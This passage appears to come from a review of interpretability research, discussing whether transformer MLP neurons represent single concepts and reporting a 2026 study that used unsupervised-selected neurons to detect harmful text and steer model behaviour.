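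Another reason to expect neurons that each represent one concept is theoretical. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks that models pack many concepts into the residual stream but not into the neurons that read from it, because packing them in both places would create too much interference and the residual stream needs compression more. However, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Even without superposition, neurons might not line up with concepts, because a network with no more concepts than neurons could still spread each concept over several neurons, as a rotated layer does.

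Researchers can test neurons in practice by using them as detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and by what they contribute, without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. Using them to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.
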